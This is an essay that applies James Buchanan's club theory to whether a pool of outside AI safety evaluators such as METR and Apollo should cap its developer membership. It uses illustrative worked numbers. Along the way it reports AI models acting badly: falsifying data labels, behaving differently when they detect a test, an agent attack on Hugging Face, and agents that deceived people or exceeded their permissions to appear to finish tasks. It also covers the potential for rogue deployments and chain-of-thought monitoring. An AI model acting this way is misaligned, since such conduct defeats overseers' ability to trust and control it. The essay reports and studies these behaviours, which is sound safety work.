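# Should a shared pool of outside AI safety evaluators limit its membership?

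## Outside safety evaluators and what a pool of them would share

An outside safety evaluation is a test or review of an AI system by people who do not work for the company that built it. The evaluators look for ways the system could do serious harm. They may check whether it can break into computer networks, would help someone make a biological weapon, or would secretly work against its developer's instructions. Some evaluators also examine how the company monitors its models and how its managers decide that a model is safe enough to use or sell.

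A few small organisations do much of the outside safety evaluation for the developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. The same evaluators work for several developers, so the developers already share expert labour, though nobody planned it. They could also share it deliberately through a pool, an arrangement in which several developers use the same evaluators and their tools. A pool that admitted every developer might leave its evaluators with too much work. One remedy would be a membership cap, meaning a fixed maximum number of developers. The economist James Buchanan published a theory for this sort of problem in 1965, to work out how many people should share a facility that gets worse as it fills up.

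### Who the evaluators are

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most capable AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. According to its website, METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It relies mainly on donations and accepts no funding from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free access to their models.

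Apollo Research specialises in "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. It is a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose) and says it ran evaluations for all the major AI labs in 2025. It also builds software for monitoring AI agents.

Governments do some of the testing too. In a survey of developers by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, OpenAI listed the American and British government institutes for AI safety alongside METR, Apollo and the security firm Pattern Labs. OpenAI said that outside assessors had received both early versions of its o3 model and the final candidates for release (*Indicator Survey Responses 02*, 2025). Other evaluators are specialists, such as SecureBio, which works on biological risks.

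OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it invites outside evaluators because their tests help to validate its safety claims, guard against blind spots and make risks more visible. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. A reasoned conclusion from an evaluator who has seen that material partly substitutes for publishing it.

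The public has a related but different interest in outside evaluation, because public information seldom lets a reader tell whether a developer softened or withheld a bad result. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply, and that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies that check their own work. A developer that wants credibility therefore needs an evaluator with enough time and access to find bad results.

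### From remote testing to working inside the company

In the simplest kind of evaluation, the evaluator sends questions and tasks to a nearly finished model over a remote connection and studies its responses, seeing roughly what a customer would see. A developer can also show the evaluator the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. It can provide checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training, or give access to the model's internal parameters (white-box access). It can also hand over training records and internal documents, and let the evaluator interview staff.

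Apollo's test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows the problem with narrow access. Apollo had a near-final version for three days and could read its chain of thought on two of them. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but 41–51% of Astra's samples also included a remark that it might be in a test. A model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* records that the evaluators therefore concluded the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

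More days of remote testing would help only up to a point. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argued that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release, when a misaligned model might, for example, tamper with its successor's training. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company monitors the model everywhere it runs. Apollo's main example was the summer 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The behaviour arose much earlier in development than outsiders usually test, so a test of the final version could not have caught it.

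Apollo stands to gain from this conclusion because it offers the service it recommends. The argument still holds, at least for risks that arise before release, because nobody can inspect a company's monitoring by querying its finished model.

The alternative is an embedded evaluator, whose staff work inside the developer with access to internal models, records and employees. Brundage and colleagues defined four "assurance levels" for such work, ranging from level one, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, to level four, where they could rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026 the group placed the best existing practice at level one, recommended level two as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and judged levels three and four not yet feasible.

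### The agreements of autumn 2026

Two developers moved in this direction within five weeks of each other. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like" access. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and works in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, and in early talks with several other organisations.

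METR lists only about 25 technical staff on its website. If all six people come from that group, a single developer is using about a quarter of it.

*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their tasks differ a good deal.

- Apollo is sending a team of six for four months. The team will study whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) divides the work into four areas: whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone reading the model's reasoning would notice.
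- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests. It takes no payment, and OpenAI must approve the staff it sends.
- Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and the main readers of its results will be OpenAI's own researchers. To the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz this looked much like contract work, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, put it.

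Evaluators described as "embedded" can have very different levels of access. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI responded, in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. The number of evaluators is therefore a poor measure of how much evaluation a developer receives, because six people who can question anyone will probably learn more in a month than six who need permission for each conversation.

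All of this access is voluntary and rests on pledges the companies made in September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face attack came out. Anthropic first committed to stronger independent assessment, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 29 September, leaders of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control: internal controls on models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest.

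The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as a formal version of industry self-regulation, with a vague reference to possible later laws. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's four agreements plausibly satisfy the accord but clearly fall short of Altman's earlier promise. He also gave the company credit for acting voluntarily.

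Any developer could refuse to join a pool or leave it later, so each would have to believe that membership made it better off. If the six signatories keep their word, each needs an outside evaluator, but the organisations able to do the deepest work remain small.

### Rival goods, public goods and clubs

Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can keep people from using it. A sandwich is both, while a street lamp is neither. The lamp lights the pavement for every passer-by, and its owner cannot withhold the light from those who did not pay. Goods like this are called public goods, and private sellers tend to supply too few of them because people can use them without paying.

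A swimming pool falls between the sandwich and the street lamp. It is excludable because a fence and a gate can keep people out. A third swimmer takes nothing from the two already in the water, but by the fortieth, people are bumping into each other and each new arrival makes everyone's swim worse. Congestion is this loss of quality that members suffer when others use the shared good. The pool is a club good, which means that its owner can withhold it from non-members and that members can share it without loss until it becomes crowded.

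The fortieth person to enter a swimming pool notices that it is crowded, but doesn't bear the annoyance he or she causes the other thirty-nine. People deciding for themselves whether to swim will therefore tend to overcrowd the pool, so a club may want a rule limiting numbers.

In a pool for AI evaluation, the developers are the members and the evaluators are the resource they share. A developer joins to have evaluators test its models and review its practices, so each additional developer needs time from the same people. A developer could also become overloaded, since OpenAI now hosts four evaluators who all need its engineers' attention. That is a real problem, but limiting the number of developers in the pool would not solve it.

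### Three things to share

The comparison with a swimming pool is too simple because evaluators have more than one thing to offer, and not all of what they offer gets crowded when more members share it.

Their working time does. An hour that a METR researcher spends reading Anthropic's training records is an hour in which that researcher cannot look at OpenAI's. While the staff have slack, a new member costs the others little. Once everyone is busy, the evaluators must give each developer fewer hours, make some of them wait, or hire. Timing makes this worse, because developers do not space out their releases for the evaluators' convenience. Apollo's list of assessments has entries for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day, 5 February 2026. (Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of the Anthropic model, though the coincidence of dates need not be the reason.)

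Test suites and computing tools are different because they can be reused. A test suite is a collection of tasks and the software needed to run them. For AI agents, that software is a large part of the work because, as OpenAI explains in its guidance on third-party evaluations, a model's performance now depends on the environment in which it acts and on the "harness", the surrounding setup through which it uses tools and keeps track of information. An evaluator that has built a test suite can run it on another developer's model without using it up, but can still withhold it. The suite is therefore a club good, and more members can share it with little crowding.

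There are exceptions. Computing hardware in use for one evaluation is unavailable for another, although the developer under assessment often supplies it, as OpenAI does for Transluce. Someone also has to spend time adapting each suite to each developer's systems. And a secret test loses its value if it leaks into a model's training data, a risk that presumably grows with the number of companies that handle it. Suites also become obsolete for reasons unrelated to membership. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon nearly saturated Apollo's tests of sabotage capability, scoring so high that the tests could no longer measure its limits. Apollo would need harder tests regardless of how many developers it served.

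Published findings are a public good. Anyone with an internet connection can read METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), including legislators and Anthropic's competitors, and one person reading it leaves no less for others. A pool could restrict such findings to its members only by keeping them secret. Some evidence does stay secret, since developers have sought considerable control over what evaluators may publish, as Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). But a confidential finding about one developer's model normally stays with that developer and its evaluator, so other members of a pool would not see it either.

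| What the evaluators offer | Does one developer's use leave less for others? | Can a pool keep outsiders from it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working time | Yes, once staff are busy | Yes |
| Test suites and software | Hardly, unless the tests leak | Yes |
| Computing hardware | Yes, unless each developer brings its own | Yes |
| Published findings | No | No |

If the reason for a cap is crowding, the cap has to be mainly about evaluators' working time, with leaks of secret tests a lesser worry. A pool could set different limits for different services, such as admitting a few developers to embedded evaluation and letting many more run its test software.

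No such pool exists. Each of the autumn 2026 agreements is between one developer and one evaluator, with its own scope and duration. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, but that does not make the two companies members of a shared pool, and neither has a say in whether METR takes on a third. Some parts of a collective arrangement are in place. METR covered four companies in a single exercise for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly about safety standards, and the AI Evaluator Forum has published minimum conditions for evaluators' work. None of these limits the number of developers. No one appears to have published work applying club theory to AI evaluators, so the case for a cap has to rest on the theory itself and on experience with comparable arrangements elsewhere.

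## Buchanan's model of the best club size

In the early 1960s, economists had an old theory of private goods and a much newer theory of public goods, due mainly to Paul Samuelson. Members of a group divide a private good among themselves, but each member consumes the whole of a pure public good. Buchanan (1965), in *An Economic Theory of Clubs*, pointed out that few goods are purely public and that nobody had a general theory of the wide range between private and public goods.

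Buchanan thought economists lacked an account of how many people should share a good. The best sharing group for a private good is one person or household, while the group for a pure public good has no upper limit, because a newcomer takes nothing from anyone and can help to pay. Most goods fall in between, and the best group size depends on people's circumstances as well as on the good. Buchanan noted that European hotels had more shared bathrooms than American ones, and that rich communities had private swimming pools while people on middle incomes shared them.

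Economists usually treat a person's well-being as depending on how much of each good is available, but Buchanan made it depend also on how many people share each good. This applies even to shoes, since a pair is worth less to someone who has to take turns wearing it. Similarly, sharing a monthly haircut with one other person amounts to half a haircut a month. Economists had been able to ignore the number of sharers because it is always one for private goods.

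The number of sharers affects costs too. A golf club with more members can charge each of them lower dues for the same course. So a newcomer does two things to the existing members, crowding them and relieving them of part of the bill, and the best membership balances the two. Nobody has to decide beforehand whether a good is public or private. If the best number turns out to be large, the good is mostly public, and if it is small, mostly private. (Buchanan set aside people who join a club for the company. His theory covers only those who join for the sake of the thing shared.)

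### The two conditions

*Club goods and local public goods*, a textbook chapter, gives a simplified version of the algebra. A facility of size G costs C to provide, and the club's n members split the cost equally. Each member pays C/n and spends x, the rest of their income, on other things. A member's well-being is U(x, G, n), which rises with x and G and falls with n once the facility is crowded. The club chooses G and n to maximize U for a typical member.

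Take membership first, with the facility fixed. When one more person joins, each member's share of the bill falls from C/n to C/(n + 1). The saving is C divided by n(n + 1), which for all but the smallest clubs is close to C/n². Let h be the harm that the newcomer's crowding does to each existing member, expressed in money. Members gain from admitting people as long as the saving exceeds the harm, so at the best membership

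h = C/n².

Doubling the membership cuts the saving to a quarter, while the harm from crowding usually stays the same or grows. Eventually the harm exceeds the saving, and the club should then stop admitting members. If there is no crowding, h is zero and the club should never stop, which is why Buchanan remarked that for a pure public good even a club containing everybody is too small.

Now fix the membership and let the facility vary. Let b be the value to each member of one more unit of it (another lane in the swimming pool, say) and c the cost of that unit. Each member pays c/n towards it, so the club should keep building until

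b = c/n.

If every member satisfies this condition, the values they place on the last unit add up to its cost, which is the rule Samuelson had derived for public goods. Buchanan's requirement is stricter because each member's payment for the last unit has to match its value to that member. Samuelson's rule requires only the totals to match, so it can hold even when one member pays far more for the last unit than it is worth to him and another pays far less.

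A club has to choose its membership and the size of its facility together. The Fraser Institute's *Clubs and Externalities* explains that a larger swimming pool can comfortably hold more swimmers, and more swimmers need a larger pool. Buchanan therefore drew one line showing the best membership for each facility size and another showing the best facility size for each membership. He took the point where they cross as the solution.

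The two lines may not cross at a useful point, or they may coincide. *Clubland Revisited*, a working paper from Louvain in Belgium, contains several such cases. Suppose golfers care only about how much course there is per player, and a course twice as large costs twice as much. A club of 200 with two courses is then as good for each member as a club of 100 with one. The two lines coincide, and every point on them is equally good. Berglas and Pines (1981), in *Clubs, Local Public Goods and Transportation Models*, derived the same result from a more general model, in which group size is irrelevant if crowding depends only on users per unit of the facility and every unit costs the same.

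If members also like a large facility for its own sake, as students may like a university with a larger library, the best club includes everybody. A smaller club can be best only if something gets worse with scale, such as unit costs that rise or members who dislike large numbers for their own sake. This seriously restricts the theory, but it matters less when a club cannot enlarge its facility, at least for some years, because then only the membership condition applies. The example below therefore holds the number of evaluators fixed and has members split the cost equally, with no extra charge for the crowding they cause.

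### A worked example

Suppose several developers share one team of evaluators, which costs $12 million a year however many developers it serves. Each developer would gain $10 million a year from a thorough evaluation by an uncrowded team. Each member of the pool reduces every developer's annual gain by a third of a million dollars, because the evaluators have less time for each developer. These figures are invented to illustrate the model, and nobody has estimated the real ones.

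With n members, each developer gains 10, loses n/3 to crowding and pays 12/n, so its net benefit in millions of dollars is

10 − n/3 − 12/n.

(The formula charges even a lone member a third of a million for crowding, which is slightly odd but keeps the algebra simple.)

| Members | Lost to crowding, each | Fee, each | Net benefit, each | Net benefit, all members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.3 | 12.0 | −2.3 | −2.3 |
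| 6 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 36.0 |
| 15 | 5.0 | 0.8 | 4.2 | 63.0 |
| 28 | 9.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 6.7 |
| 29 | 9.7 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −2.3 |

A single developer would not hire the team, because the team costs 12 and would be worth less than 10 to that developer. In Buchanan's swimming pool example, the pool also costs too much for one person, so anyone who wants to swim has to find others to share it with.

The average-benefit optimum, meaning the membership that gives each member the largest net benefit, is six. It follows from the membership condition. The harm h is 1/3 and the saving is 12/n², and these are equal when n² is 36. The whole numbers on either side confirm it. When the sixth developer joins, each fee falls from 2.4 to 2.0, which is more than the extra third of a million lost to crowding. A seventh would save each of the others only 0.29. (Six companies signed the White House accord, but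 that is a coincidence and no argument for the number.)

The total-benefit optimum, the membership size that gives all members together the largest net benefit, is fifteen. Fees don't affect this optimum, because the evaluators cost 12 in total however many developers share the bill. Adding a developer raises the total only if it gains more from its evaluation than the others lose by its joining. The fifteenth developer gets an evaluation worth 5.0 and reduces the other fourteen's combined benefit by 4.7, so the total rises. A sixteenth would lower the total, because it would gain 4.7 and reduce the others' combined benefit by 5.0.

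If anyone may join, membership grows well past both figures. Like the fortieth swimmer, each developer weighs only its own benefit against its own fee. The twenty-eighth gains about $240,000 by joining, but the twenty-ninth would lose about $80,000, so membership stops growing at 28. At that size, crowding has removed more than nine-tenths of each evaluation's value, and the 28 developers together gain little more than a tenth of what fifteen would.

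Neither optimum would last without a rule limiting membership. A sixteenth developer would gain 3.9 by joining a pool of fifteen, so someone must be able to turn it away. In *On Membership in Clubs*, Fraser and Hollander (1990) criticised earlier theorists for overlooking this. Those theorists described clubs as voluntary but let an imaginary government choose the number of members. Fraser and Hollander observed that if people who would gain from joining remain outside, some unspecified mechanism must be rationing the places.

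With these figures, members lose little when the pool grows from six, the average-benefit optimum, to ten. Each gets about 5.5 million, only half a million less, and the four extra developers also get about 5.5 million each. If the right target is the total-benefit optimum, mistakenly capping the pool at six would therefore harm the developers left out much more than a pool of ten would harm the six inside.

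### Six members or fifteen

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1973 that Buchanan's answer was not Pareto optimal, meaning that some change could make someone better off without making anyone else worse off. In the worked example, suppose that a pool of six admits nine more developers. The original six lose 1.8 each, or 10.8 together, and the nine newcomers gain 4.2 each, or 37.8 together. The newcomers could compensate the original six in full by giving up 1.2 each, and each newcomer would still be 3.0 better off than before. Nine developers would then be better off and none worse off, so the pool of six is not Pareto optimal.

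This is correct if the nine have no other club to join. Helpman and Hillman (1977), in *Two Remarks on Optimal Club Size*, considered a single club whose non-members do without the good. In that case, the benefit to the whole population equals the benefit to the members, so fifteen is the right answer. Ng (1978) replied in *Optimal Club Size*, and the argument continued into the next decade.

The best pool size changes if the excluded developers can hire a second team just as good as the first, at the same price. With thirty developers, two pools of fifteen would give each developer a benefit of 4.2, for a total of 126, while five pools of six would give each 6.0, for a total of 180. When every developer belongs to some pool, the total is the average benefit multiplied by a fixed number of developers, so raising the total means raising the average. If one of the five pools took a member from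 another, its own total would rise by 5.7, from 36 to 41.7. But the newcomer was adding more than that to the pool it left, so the combined total of the two pools would fall from 72 to 71.3.

Brennan and Flowers (1980), in *All "NG" up on Clubs?*, found Buchanan's answer essentially correct when the population is large relative to the best club. When the best club is relatively large, they found Ng's criticism more appropriate, though strictly valid only in one special case. Ng (1981), in *All "NG" Up On Clubs?*, objected that they had misread him as maximising the net benefit of one club, when he was maximising the net benefit of the whole population.

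The example's arithmetic supports Ng's defence. Maximising the benefit of the whole population gives a pool of fifteen when only one pool can exist, and pools of six when pools can multiply and every developer finds a place. Buchanan's rule gives six in both cases, so it is a shortcut that works only in the second. McNutt (1998) describes similar conditions in *Public Goods & Club Goods*. When an unlimited number of people form many clubs, each club can look after its own members without making the overall result inefficient. Where clubs are few and people cannot easily move between them, the Buchanan–Ng framework may fit better.

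Brennan and Flowers argued that when the population is large, a club owned by its members is not substantively different from a firm that sells access. Berglas and Pines proved a similar result, that competing firms can provide the service as efficiently as clubs if the population divides exactly into clubs of the best size. The difference matters only when there is room for few clubs or firms, since a lone provider faces little competition.

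Outside safety evaluation looks much more like the case with few clubs. METR has committed about a quarter of its technical staff to a single developer, and a second pool would need another team with similar skills, which nobody could hire quickly. For the next few years, the total-benefit optimum seems the better guide to pool size, and a cap that maximised only existing members' benefit would be too tight. If many more evaluators enter the field, the average-benefit optimum will become more relevant.

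### What Buchanan wanted from the theory

The usual defence of Buchanan's smaller number draws heavily on the economist Charles Tiebout's 1956 model, in which people move between towns until they find the mix of taxes and services that suits them best. Many textbooks treat clubs as a formal version of the same idea, and where there are many towns, excluded people can go elsewhere. But Boettke and Marciano (2017), in *The Distance between Buchanan's 'An Economic Theory of Clubs'*, showed from an unpublished manuscript that Buchanan disagreed with Tiebout and thought that mobility caused inefficiency. Ng had made a similar point against his critics, citing Buchanan himself. So the defence may be sound, but it was probably not why Buchanan wrote the model as he did.

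Buchanan's reasons had more to do with Samuelson. To decide how much each person should pay for a public good, Samuelson used a "social welfare function", a formula for weighing one person's well-being against another's. Buchanan thought this was arbitrary, because whoever wrote the formula would have to guess what other people wanted, and taxing people based on that guess would be coercion. Marciano (2021), in *James Buchanan*, used Buchanan's private papers and letters to argue that Buchanan invented his theory of clubs to do without such a formula. On this account, filling the gap between private and public goods was only part of his purpose.

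Buchanan's alternative came from the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, who held that a tax should be a price everyone agrees to pay. The price can differ from person to person, because people value the same public service differently. A club makes this possible because members join by choice and each pays a share that reflects what membership is worth to them. Buchanan called equal sharing a convenient assumption that the analysis did not need.

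In the argument with Ng, adding up the benefits of fifteen developers to get 63 looks like the sort of outside calculation that Buchanan distrusted, because no outsider can observe what an evaluation is worth to each company. Compensation avoids this problem. If nine newcomers offer to pay higher fees than the original six, and the six accept, all fifteen have agreed and nobody has had to compare one company's welfare with another's. A pool of fifteen would therefore seem to meet Wicksell's standard if the newcomers paid more, but not if everyone paid the same, because the original six would then vote against it.

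According to Marciano, Buchanan also believed that people in a large group take everyone else's behaviour as given and leave others to pay. In a small group, people respond to one another and may contribute so that the others will too. Even a small group needs the power to exclude those who don't pay, and Buchanan looked to property rights to provide it. A pool with a few developers is the kind of small group in which he was hopeful that people would cooperate.

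In the early 1950s Buchanan wanted motorists to pay for the delays they caused. By 1964 he had concluded that nobody could measure the cost of those delays properly, and he counted congestion in the theory only as a reduction in the benefit each member expects. The worked example does the same, subtracting n/3 from the benefit without charging anyone for the congestion.

Historians have argued recently about whether Buchanan built his theory to justify racial segregation. A 2023 article by William Darity, M'Balou Camara and Nancy MacLean about the economist W. H. Hutt left the impression that he did, by linking Hutt's remarks on "exclusive clubs" to Buchanan's paper. *Buchanan and Clubs, How Dubious Was the Concept?*, a response hosted by the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, rejects this for lack of evidence and maintains that Buchanan was working on how to price public goods.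 The Mercatus Center is hardly neutral, since Buchanan taught at the same university and his papers are there. Still, the 1955 letters that Marciano quotes are about pricing, which supports the response.

Berglas and Pines proved that sorting people into separate clubs by taste is generally efficient, even when nobody minds who the other members are. The Louvain paper had already described a town in which the rich organise an excellent school and the poor organise a cheap one. Both schools satisfy Buchanan's conditions, but the paper's point was that few people would defend the result on that ground. This kind of efficiency takes the distribution of money as given, so a pool of wealthy developers with the best evaluators and a pool of poorer developers with whoever is left could satisfy the same conditions.

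### Assumptions behind the numbers

The answers of six and fifteen depend on several simplifications, which are more plausible for swimmers than for companies that build AI.

- Members are identical. Buchanan had a single person consider sharing a pool with others who were the same in all respects. In the worked example every developer gains 10 and takes up the same amount of the evaluators' time, although a company with a dozen models in development would presumably need more of it than a company with one.
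- Crowding is anonymous, which means that only the number of members matters and not who they are. Berglas and Pines assumed this in their proof about sorting. The members of an evaluation pool, however, compete with one another, and a developer may care a great deal which other companies its evaluators work for.
- Exclusion is cheap. Buchanan believed that, with flexible enough property law, a club could keep non-members out in almost any imaginable case. An evaluator can certainly decline to work for a company, but it cannot keep a published finding from anyone.
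- Members can see the quality of what they get. A swimmer notices at once that the water is crowded. A developer can count the hours that evaluators spend on its models, but if they miss something because they were short of time, it may never find out.
- The club has no effect on outsiders. Fraser and Hollander made this assumption too, and noted that they were following the rest of the literature. For safety evaluations it is very doubtful, because a dangerous model that slips through can harm people who belong to no pool.
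- The population divides into full clubs. With pools of six, eighteen developers fit exactly, but twenty leave two companies over, and the proof that competing firms would do as well as clubs no longer applies.

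## What developers gain from a larger pool

In the worked example, a new member helped the others only by lowering their fees. That fits a swimming pool, where existing members gain nothing else when someone joins. But an evaluator who has worked at several developers may do better work at each of them, and may learn things about the industry that no single company could show. These gains favour a larger pool, but the case for a cap depends on how much the seventh or the sixteenth member adds, and some of the gains run out long before that.

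### The cost of building tests

Evaluators do much of their work before they meet any developer. Someone has to design the tasks, find out how long they take a skilled person, and build the software that runs them. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) gives an idea of the scale. It says each of METR's three main programmes (capabilities, monitoring and risk assessment) could make good use of about $5 million in 2026, though this is a fundraising target, not a record of spending.

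If developers split a $5 million bill equally, each new member saves the others less than the previous one did. The second member saves the first member $2.5 million, the fourth saves each of the other three about $417,000, and the tenth saves each of the other nine only about $56,000.

The cost of building tests recurs, however, because models improve until the old tests are too easy. Most of METR's original tasks took human contractors eight hours or less, and by autumn 2025 the leading models could complete many of them, so METR was building longer ones. When METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 the following June, it used 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not set an upper limit on what the model could do without more hard tasks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the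 abilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure.

Higher costs make a somewhat larger pool worthwhile for its members. If the team in the worked example cost $24 million a year instead of $12 million, the pool size with the highest average benefit would rise from six to eight or nine. The size with the highest total benefit, which does not depend on fees, would stay at fifteen.

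Developers can use some evaluation tools without joining any group. METR has released Hawk, its platform for running evaluations on a very large scale, as open-source software, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions that at least one government unit is among the intended users.

A bigger problem with the cost argument is that METR takes no payment from developers for its risk assessments, so any saving from sharing the cost goes to METR's donors. Without the fee, each developer's net benefit in the worked example is 10 − n/3, which is highest when n is one, although the total benefit is still highest when n is fifteen. On this reckoning, a developer that gets its evaluations free would prefer to have the evaluators to itself, and would welcome newcomers only if they made the evaluations better.

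### Learning from other developers' failures

An evaluator who has seen a model misbehave at one company knows what to look for at the next. For a joint exercise with four companies in early 2026, METR collected incidents of misbehavior from public documents, companies' private reports and its own tests, in which some agents had cheated. It rated each incident on how far the agent had knowingly gone beyond what the user allowed and how much it had done to avoid detection. A company working alone would have had only its own incidents and whatever its rivals chose to publish.

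The joint exercise soon helped evaluators assess a single model, Mythos 5. METR's tasks failed to set an upper limit on the model's abilities, so the evaluators relied partly on what they had learned in the exercise about trends and earlier models. They judged that Mythos 5 was roughly on trend and probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. A little extra evidence from Anthropic supported this judgment. METR has also tested the internal monitoring of AI agents at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its staff presumably asked better questions at the second company because of what they had learned at the first.

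How quickly this gain shrinks depends on how common the failures are. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose a kind of failure has a 30% chance of appearing at any one developer, independently of the others. In a pool of n developers, the chance that the evaluators have seen it at least once is then 1 − 0.7ⁿ. For a rarer failure, with a 5% chance at each developer, the chance is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

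| Members | Chance of having met the common failure | Chance of having met the rare failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 5% |
| 2 | 51% | 10% |
| 4 | 76% | 19% |
| 6 | 88% | 26% |
| 10 | 97% | 40% |
| 15 | over 99% | 54% |

Six developers are enough to reveal most common failures, and the next nine add little. For rare failures, the fifteenth developer still adds about half as much as the first. If the worst accidents are also rare, this is an argument for a fairly large pool.

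Real developers build similar models in similar ways, so they are not independent samples. Evaluators would therefore learn more from a company with unusual methods than from one that closely resembles existing members, and the number of members does not reflect that difference.

The table also assumes that evaluators can use at one company what they learned at another, which firewalls may prevent. Ajeya Cotra, who ran the joint exercise, recalled in *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026) that for months, even within METR, only a "tiny silo" of staff could see and discuss all the evidence. Once they could talk to more people, new considerations and ways of looking at the problem came up.

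### METR's exercise with four companies

The joint exercise is the closest thing so far to a working pool. It covered 16 February to 16 March 2026, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR had planned since the previous autumn to assess each company as a whole rather than one model at a time, and to combine the results into an assessment of the industry.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR gathered much of this information through a questionnaire. Cotra wrote that each question needed an obvious connection to misalignment, so METR could not make open-ended requests, such as for a detailed description of a company's training. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before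 METR received them.

METR then wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which of their non-public information it could disclose, METR wrote the public report. That report runs to more than 300 pages, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements. A company could withdraw silently or have its own confidential details removed, but none had the right to approve the joint report.

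Companies have often had more control over reports about themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it required no redactions. It could also edit the summary that METR (2026) wrote after testing Claude Opus 5.5. METR may have found it easier to insist on the last word in its report on four companies because the report belonged to none of them. But an evaluator can also get better terms when working with one company. In its later assessment of Anthropic alone, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

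The exercise looked mainly at whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months.

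Several findings supported this conclusion. The agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check, but they were much weaker at strategic judgement and stealth. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish or appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality.

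METR could have published some of this in four separate reports, but it could not have used them to set a limit on the risk across all four companies at the same time, with the same questions. This consistency is especially useful now because, as *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) explains, there are no settled methods for measuring the danger, and companies do not make standardised claims that outsiders can check. METR said it could make a statement about risk without the caveats of its earlier projects because of both the breadth of the analysis and the depth of its access, so the number of companies was only part of the reason.

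All four companies in the joint exercise also stated that they did not use model designs that allow long reasoning in "neuralese", an internal code that people cannot read. This matters because monitoring an agent's reasoning works only if someone can read it. A joint report can also describe an incident without identifying the company involved, which is impossible when the report covers only one company.

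METR deliberately gave up one potential benefit of a larger pool when it "made efforts not to invite salient comparisons between companies" on capabilities or safety. Readers of the public report learn that monitoring varied in quality but get little help working out whose was best, so customers cannot use the report to reward the safer company. The restraint is understandable, since a company that expected to come last might have refused to take part. But a pool that avoids comparisons loses much of the pressure to improve that a larger membership could create.

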